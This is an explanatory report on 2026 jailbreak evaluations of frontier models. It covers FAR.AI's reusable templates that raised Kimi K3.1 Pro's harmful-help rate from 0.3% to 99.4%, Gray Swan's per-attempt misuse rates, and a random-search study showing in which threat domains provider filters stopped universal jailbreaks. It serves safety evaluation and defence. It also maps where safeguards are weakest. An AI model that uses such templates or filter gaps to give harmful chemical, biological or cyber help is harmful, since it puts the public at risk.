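Struppek and colleagues accessed the model through its official API, which DeepSeek runs and could have filtered, so the model's open weights don't fully explain the failure. The open weights do make the problem harder to fix, because DeepSeek can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

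In November 2026, FAR.AI found much the same pattern in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model gave harmful help in response to 0.3% of direct requests. The rate rose to as much as 99.4% with one short text, reused word for word.

Weak safeguards allow less harm when the model is less capable. NIST describes a joint UK and US evaluation of an earlier model, Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable US models completed 28.5.

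DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro had clearly learned to refuse these kinds of goal, since they refused nearly all of them when asked directly, but the refusal didn't carry over to the template. In the WildJailbreak experiment, training on direct requests alone left a similar but smaller gap. The two companies may have trained on many templates that did not resemble the ones FAR.AI used, so the result doesn't show that they trained only on direct requests.

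### The newest models and the rate per attempt

Developers have released several major models since FAR.AI's July tests. Gray Swan has tested some of them for its tracker, using jailbreaks that take place in a single message or over several turns. Its misuse figures give the chance that one attempt succeeds:

| Model, released November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
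| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan also runs public competitions, in which participants attack models without knowing which ones they are. In a November contest with 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

These rates are low, but they can't be compared with AISI's hours or FAR.AI's dollars, because two models with the same rate can differ in how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak. For example, two models could each be tested with 100 attacks on each of 100 goals, and each give harmful help in response to 300 of the 10,000 prompts, a success rate of 3% per attempt. If three attacks work on every goal for the first model and the other 97 never work, someone who tries the attacks in random order will reach a universal jailbreak after about 25 of them on average. The second model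 has no universal jailbreak among the 100 attacks if each one works on exactly three goals.

The three measures also count different kinds of effort. An expert at AISI can learn from each refusal and change approach, so the fiftieth attempt may be far more likely to work than the first. FAR.AI's prices include the attacks that failed the first stage, the extra prompts needed to confirm a success, and what each company charges for access. Gray Swan's rate includes none of these, so a model with a lower success rate per attempt could still be cheaper to break.

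This makes it hard to say whether the newest models are safer than those from July. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon did face the same benchmark, so their figures can be compared, and GPT-6.2 Astra resists Gray Swan's misuse attacks better. The figures don't establish whether a universal jailbreak exists for either model.

### What outside tests can't settle

Outside evaluators usually test a model and its filters together. This is the right way to measure how safe a product is, but it can hide what the model learned from safety training.

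Timm and colleagues recorded how often each service blocked a direct request before the model generated anything. The table averages their figures over both kinds of goal, and notes whether random search found a universal jailbreak in that domain:

| Kind of threat | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82%, none | 99%, none | 90%, none | 100%, none |
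| Cyber | 0%, found | 0%, found | 88%, none | 100%, none |
| Chemical | 39%, found | 1%, found | 1%, none | 100%, none |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6%, found | 0%, found | 11%, none | 100%, none |
| Explosives | 0%, found | 0%, found | 8%, none | 100%, none |

Random search found no universal jailbreak wherever the service blocked more than 80% of direct requests. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, it failed only in biology, the one domain where their services blocked most direct requests. This suggests that filters account for much of the difference between domains, though the blocking rates cover only direct requests, and a template might get past the same filter.

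GPT-5.6 Sol is the exception, because its service blocked few chemical, nuclear or explosives requests before the model saw them, yet no attack was universal. Something later in the process must have stopped the attacks, possibly the model's own refusals or a filter that reads its reasoning or answers. The baseline test does not measure Claude Fable 5's own refusals, because no direct request reached the model.

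Timm and colleagues also asked each model to label the goals as harmful or harmless, and counted a blocked request as a "harmful" label. Nearly every goal got that label from all four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two that were jailbroken. So these two can mostly recognise the goals as harmful when they are stated plainly. The test doesn't show whether they fail to recognise the same goals inside a template, or recognise them and help anyway.

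A second gap is that outside evaluators can't check whether a developer has trained its model on the attacks they use. FAR.AI's building blocks mostly come from public sources, so a developer may have trained on many of them. FAR.AI also gave the companies its unredacted results to help them improve their safeguards. This is good for security, but it will make the same attacks less informative with each round of testing.

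The leaderboard also contains only harmful goals, with no harmless requests in the same templates to reveal over-refusal.

A failed search can't prove that no attack exists. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, including AISI's automated technique from February, because they cost more to run, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models. Claude Fable 5's clean result is therefore compatible with AISI's record of breaking every system it had tested by late 2025, as the two organisations used different attackers with different amounts of time.

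FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, about two weeks after Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier. Anthropic could strengthen or loosen that classifier at any time without changing the model's name, and the July score would then no longer apply to the system people were using.
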